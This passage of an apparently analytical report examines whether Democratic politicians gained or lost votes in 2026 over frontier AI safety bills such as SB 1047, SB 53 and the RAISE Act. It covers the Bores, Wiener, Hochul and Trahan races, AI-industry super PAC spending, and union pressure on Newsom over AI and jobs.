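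| Senate Democrats vote to remove the moratorium, July 2025 | 65% of Harris voters against a ban | Yes | Possible, but other reasons were enough |
| Polis backs a pause in state laws, 2025 | 65% of Harris voters nationally against a ban | No | Unlikely |
| Newsom signs SB 53, September 2025 | No poll on the bill; 77% of California adults for mandatory tests and safety plans | Yes, in part of what they wanted | Possible |
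| Jeffries takes no position on preemption, December 2025 | 70% of Harris voters against a ban | Unclear | Unlikely |
| Hochul signs a weakened RAISE Act, December 2025 | 87% of New York Democrats for a stronger version, on a one-sided description | Partly | Possible on signing, unlikely on the changes |
| Trahan proposes to override state frontier laws, June and July 2026 | 63% of her district's likely voters against weakening such laws | No | Unlikely on the override, possible on the July exemptions |
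| Trahan proposes a federal floor, November 2026 | 61% of Democrats nationally for a federal minimum in 2025 | Yes | Possible |

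## The 2026 elections as a test

No Democrat is known to have lost votes in 2026 for opposing a frontier AI bill or backing federal preemption. Kathy Hochul, who weakened the RAISE Act, and Lori Trahan, who proposed to override it, won re-election in November. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, lost a primary in June after an AI industry group spent about $8 million against him. AI regulation was a central issue only in Bores's race, and no exit poll broken down by party or union household seems to be public for any of the four races.

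### Bores and the AI industry's money

Bores ran for an open seat in New York's 12th district, which covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary on 23 June effectively decided the winner. Micah Lasher, another state Assembly member, beat him 39% to 35%, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”* gives Bores 34%. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with about 10%. Only registered Democrats could vote, so this result needs no breakdown by party.

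Bores campaigned on reining in AI companies, and some of their investors campaigned against him. Leading the Future, the fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, is a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. One of the early ads against Bores said that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Leading the Future spent $8.16 million against him, about 30% of its spending on primaries that year and more than five times what it spent on any other Democrat.

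Supporters of regulation spent at least as much on his side. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reports that Public First Action, which Anthropic partly funds, spent $10 million in the race. Brad Carson, the ARI president who later objected to the preemption in Trahan's bill, co-founded the group.

Our Town Downtown attributes $27 million in super PAC spending entirely to committees tied to technology and AI companies, but its article *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* gives that figure for all super PACs in the race. The second version is more likely, because the total matches the roughly $17 million from the two AI groups plus the $10 million that former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent to help Lasher. So the two AI groups spent fairly similar amounts, and the largest imbalance came from a donor who wasn't part of the fight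 over AI.

Lasher had other advantages. He had worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and had been Hochul's director of policy, and both endorsed him. Israel was a main subject of the campaign in the district, which has the country's largest Jewish constituency, but the leading candidates mostly agreed about it. Lasher presented himself as the most experienced candidate and promised to make the Democrats a stronger opposition party. He did not campaign against the RAISE Act, so a Democrat who liked the law could vote for him without opposing it.

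The attacks may have helped Bores. WUWM reported the day before the vote that the flood of ads, mail and texts seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field, and Jewish Insider made a similar point afterwards. Bores, a two-term assemblyman, finished more than 20 points ahead of a Kennedy. But the $10 million spent on his behalf also made him better known, and nobody knows how he would have done if neither AI group had spent money on the race.

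If concern about AI had moved another 2% of the electorate from Lasher to Bores, the gap between them would have shrunk by four points, almost all of Lasher's lead. Some of Bores's 35% may already have been voters who cared about AI. Without a poll that asked people why they chose a candidate, the result doesn't show whether the RAISE Act won him votes or hardly mattered.

The clearest attempt in 2026 to punish a Democrat over a frontier AI bill targeted Bores, who had supported one. Alyssa Cass, a strategist who worked with his campaign, told The New Republic that the industry wanted members of Congress to believe "the cost of trying to regulate the AI oligarchs is complete political destruction". She had an interest in describing it that way, but her account is plausible because Leading the Future's $8 million is hard to explain if the group only wanted to keep one new member out of a House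 of 435. To a state legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar bill, the threat of millions of dollars in attack ads is more visible than a poll showing 84% support.

### Wiener's victory over Pelosi's candidate

Wiener's race looks at first like a verdict on SB 1047, the bill he wrote, because Pelosi opposed it in 2024 and in May 2026 endorsed Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, over him. With about half the votes counted in the top-two primary on 2 June, Wiener had 41.3%, Chan 28.6% and the technology entrepreneur Saikat Chakrabarti 14.9%, according to SFist's *Wiener and Chan Look Likely to Be Headed to November Ballot* (2026).

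Wiener also won the election on 3 November. Chan conceded the next day, when Wiener led 55% to 44% with about 57% of the vote counted, as KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* reported. She expected the final margin to be much narrower.

Pelosi's endorsement of Chan probably had little to do with AI. CBS News' *Wiener claims victory in race for Pelosi's congressional seat after Chan concedes* reports that many people saw it as a rebuke to Wiener for announcing his candidacy before Pelosi announced her retirement. Chan ran to Wiener's left, not as a stand-in for the opponents of SB 1047, and on primary night she warned the country's billionaires that "we're coming for you". A San Franciscan who wanted Congress to be tough on technology companies could have had reasons to vote for either candidate.

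The campaign was mostly about other subjects. Wiener concentrated on housing, public transport, health care and opposition to Trump. Israel also became a central topic. The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi’s San Francisco seat in US midterms* reports that both candidates accused the country of genocide, but only Chan supported a full arms embargo. Wiener's victory statement listed reining in "the threat of artificial intelligence" after the cost of living, the wars and corruption.

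Wiener is the best-known author of AI safety bills in any state legislature, but his main AI controversy in the race was over a campaign chatbot that parodied Chan. According to *Scott Wiener Wins San Francisco Congressional Seat From Nancy Pelosi*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, his campaign launched the chatbot and advertised it on billboards, then withdrew both after five days when Pelosi and other Democratic women condemned them. The chatbot was meant to draw attention to Chan's record on housing and transport.

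Wiener's bills did not win him labour's support in the race either. SEIU California had endorsed SB 1047 in 2024, but the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) describes Chan as "backed by labor". Some unions may still have preferred Wiener. Unions' support for one AI bill was a poor guide to whom they would support two years later, because they choose a candidate for Congress on many grounds, including wages, health care and their history with the person. Chan had worked in the labour movement herself.

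Both candidates in San Francisco in November were Democrats, so voters could reject either one without helping Republicans. The race would have been a good test of whether a Democrat loses votes by opposing a frontier AI bill, but neither candidate campaigned against the bills.

### Hochul's and Trahan's re-elections

Hochul defeated the Republican Bruce Blakeman on 3 November. Hudson Valley Post's *New York Election Results* (2026) reported that she led by more than 20 points the next morning, with 87.6% of the vote counted. The outlet expected her lead to grow because much of heavily Democratic Westchester County had yet to report. She had won by only six points in 2022. Antonio Delgado's earlier challenge for the Democratic nomination also failed.

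Both campaigns for governor centred on affordability, CBS News (2026) reported. Hochul also repeatedly tied Blakeman to Trump, whom about two-thirds of the state's voters viewed unfavourably. The AI policy she promoted was the pause on new data centres. A $30 million advertising campaign featured the pause alongside energy rebates and childcare, according to WXXI News' *Kathy Hochul re-elected New York governor, defeats Bruce Blakeman* (2026). Fox 5 NY's *New York Gov. Kathy Hochul wins reelection, AP projects* calls the pause the first statewide moratorium of its kind. Hochul evidently thought voters would reward her for slowing down data centres, and she had much less reason to remind them of a safety law that its supporters thought she had diluted.

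Voters who resented the changes to the RAISE Act had no obvious alternative to Hochul in November. Blakeman attacked her over taxes, utility bills, crime and immigration, and he campaigned with President Trump, who had ordered his attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court.

The result for another Democrat on the same ballot gives a rough idea of whether the changes lost Hochul votes. Attorney General Letitia James, who would have to enforce the RAISE Act but did not negotiate its amendments, won by 60.2% to 39.8% with 96% of the vote counted. Hochul's lead was about the same as James's 20 points. If many Democrats had deserted Hochul over the bill but voted for the rest of the ticket, her lead should have been clearly smaller. This comparison would miss a loss of a point or two, and the two women differed in many other ways, but it makes a large loss unlikely.

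Trahan beat the Republican Gary Grossi on the same day, according to Boston 25 News' *Town-by-town results* (2026). Her support for preemption didn't lose her the election, though the result can't show whether it lost her a few points. In a spring poll conducted for her critics, 58% of her constituents said they would be less likely to support a candidate who backed weakening laws on catastrophic risk. Many of them presumably voted for her anyway. Grossi offered opponents of preemption little alternative, because it was mainly a Republican policy.

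The criticism of Trahan came mostly from colleagues and advocacy groups. WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026) reports that on 5 June, the day after she released her draft freeze on state AI laws, she was answering Democrats and campaigners who said it would fail to rein in AI companies. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that the AFL-CIO criticized the draft's preemption clause. He also reports that the leaders of House Democrats' commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

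A primary challenger could have turned that criticism into an electoral threat. Several Massachusetts Democratic primaries on 1 September were competitive, even for incumbents. Boston 25 News reported that Richard Neal held the 1st district by fewer than 7,000 votes and Stephen Lynch held the 8th by about ten points. No challenger is known to have used Trahan's AI bill against her. By then she had narrowed the bill to spare the child safety laws her constituents cared about most, which would have made such an attack harder.

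Elsewhere in the state, the AI industry-funded group Leading the Future spent $705,000 supporting Dan Koh, who won a seven-way Democratic primary in the 6th district with just over 40% of the vote and then won the seat in November. The spending didn't keep him from winning, although most voters may not have known about it. The group also spent $259,000 supporting Jay Obernolte, Trahan's Republican partner on the preemption bills.

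Trahan (2026) argued on 1 December in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. The polls suggest that most Democrats want such rules, but the election is weak evidence that they do. Democrats won at least 259 House seats, up from 214, and about 56% of the national vote, while voters mostly told pollsters that they cared about corruption and the cost of living. A party can win by that much without voters endorsing each of its policies, and Democrats in Congress didn't agree on an AI policy.

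### Why the results don't isolate AI

A bill's author can win an election without the bill's opponents losing votes. Wiener could have won because San Franciscans loved SB 1047, and every Democrat who opposed it could still have been re-elected just as comfortably. Testing whether opposition loses votes would require comparing opponents with similar Democrats who supported the bills, in races where voters knew the candidates' positions. None of the four races offered that comparison, because Bores and Wiener were supporters whose main rivals did not campaign against their bills, and Hochul and Trahan faced Republicans.

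Four races would be too few for a good test even with better match-ups. Democrats had a very good year, which helped candidates with every kind of record on AI. Spending was also uneven. Two AI groups spent about $17 million on the race for one Manhattan seat, while Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act drew no comparable campaign. AI super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by 22 June, WUWM reported, citing the campaign finance tracker OpenSecrets. These groups are likely to pick races where they expect to win or want to make an example of someone, so a candidate's result partly reflects why the groups chose that candidate.

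The earlier opponents of SB 1047 were not clearly punished for their position either. London Breed lost her election in 2024 mainly over other issues. Zoe Lofgren, who led the opposition among House Democrats, later joined the party's commission on AI, according to The New Republic's *This Could Be the Biggest Issue of 2027*. Party leaders evidently did not consider her record on SB 1047 disqualifying. The Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises corporate influence on government, complained that the commission's members were too close to big technology companies.

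Hochul and Trahan took the unpopular position, at least in part, and both kept their jobs. The 2026 results still can't rule out that fear of voters stopped other Democrats from opposing a bill at all.

### The unions and Newsom

The most explicit electoral threat against a Democrat over AI came from union leaders and had little to do with frontier AI bills. On 4 February 2026, labour leaders from Nevada and other states that vote early in Democratic presidential primaries told Gavin Newsom he would have to be tougher on the technology industry to win their support for a possible 2028 run. Bloomberg Law's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) reports that their coalition wanted him to back Californian legislation to curb AI. They argued that he couldn't run a successful campaign unless he limited AI's role in the workplace and stopped automation from destroying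 jobs.

Early states have influence beyond their size because a candidate who does badly there often runs out of money and attention before the large states vote. Unions can supply volunteers and organisers in those contests. The leaders also named a politician and said what he would lose, which no poll on SB 1047 had done. If Newsom had supported new workplace rules soon afterwards, the timing would at least have suggested that the threat worked.

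Newsom signed an executive order on AI later that spring, but it did not satisfy union leaders at the AFL-CIO's national convention in Minneapolis in June. Chrissy Lynch, president of the federation's Massachusetts branch, told Axios that the order was "not helpful" because it said the right things but only called for more research. Newsom was not there because the federation, to keep the convention from becoming too political, had not invited any likely presidential candidates.

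The delegates easily passed a resolution telling elected leaders they could stand with big technology companies or with working people, but not both. Speakers attacked software that monitors workers, algorithms that discriminate, digital copies of performers and prices set by tracking shoppers. Jamie Brown, president of National Nurses United, accused billionaires of wanting to "de-skill" and replace her members. Lynch did not want to stop the building of data centres, which provide construction jobs.

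All of these demands concerned work, jobs and everyday dealings with companies. The reported complaints against Newsom did not mention biological weapons, loss of control over AI or the SB 1047 veto. He had already signed SB 53, but the leaders who threatened him did not visibly credit him for it. A governor who wanted their support in 2028 would do better to sign a law on automated firing than to bring back liability for catastrophic harm. He could satisfy the unions completely without changing frontier AI regulation.

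The unions' pressure may still affect frontier AI bills indirectly. Axios reported that many Democrats considering a presidential run, including some governors who had previously welcomed AI projects, were calling for more AI regulation. Candidates who need to show that they aren't too close to Silicon Valley might back a safety bill. Newsom is more vulnerable to that charge than most, and the leaders from the early states also pointed to his ties with the industry.

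Newsom's approval ratings among Democrats can't show how much support he lost by vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. Approval reflects everything a governor does, and the veto came five weeks before a presidential election that overshadowed most other political news, so even a clear fall that autumn could have had many causes. In Echelon's June 2026 poll he was still among the leading candidates for 2028, so the veto had not disqualified him. But by then it was more than a year and a half old and he had signed SB 53, and some Democrats might have stopped supporting him over the veto without anyone noticing.

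A split-sample poll that mentioned the veto to only half the respondents could detect such a loss, but nobody seems to have published one. Newsom's rivals may run one privately before deciding whether to mention SB 1047 in a primary debate.
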